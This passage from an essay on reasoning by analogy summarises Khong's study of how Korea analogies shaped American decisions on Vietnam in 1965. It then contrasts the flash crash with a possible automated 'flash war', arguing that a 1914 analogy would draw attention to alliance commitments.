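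Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines what happens when leaders skip these checks, using American officials' reasoning about Vietnam in 1965. Many of them thought of Korea, where American troops had pushed back a communist invasion in 1950. The comparison encouraged them to send troops, but it also made them wary of going so far that China might intervene, as it had in Korea. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had had a more stable government, the backing of the United Nations and an enemy that had openly crossed the border. His objections did not change the decision. Khong concluded that leaders tend to pick analogies by superficial similarity and keep them despite contrary evidence.

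The flash crash and a possible flash war are alike on the surface, since both involve rivals whose computers act too fast for people to keep up, and this makes a circuit breaker seem the natural remedy. A planner who thought of July 1914 would look first at what governments had promised their allies. Someone thinking only of the crash would be unlikely to consider those promises, because traders do not pledge to defend one another.
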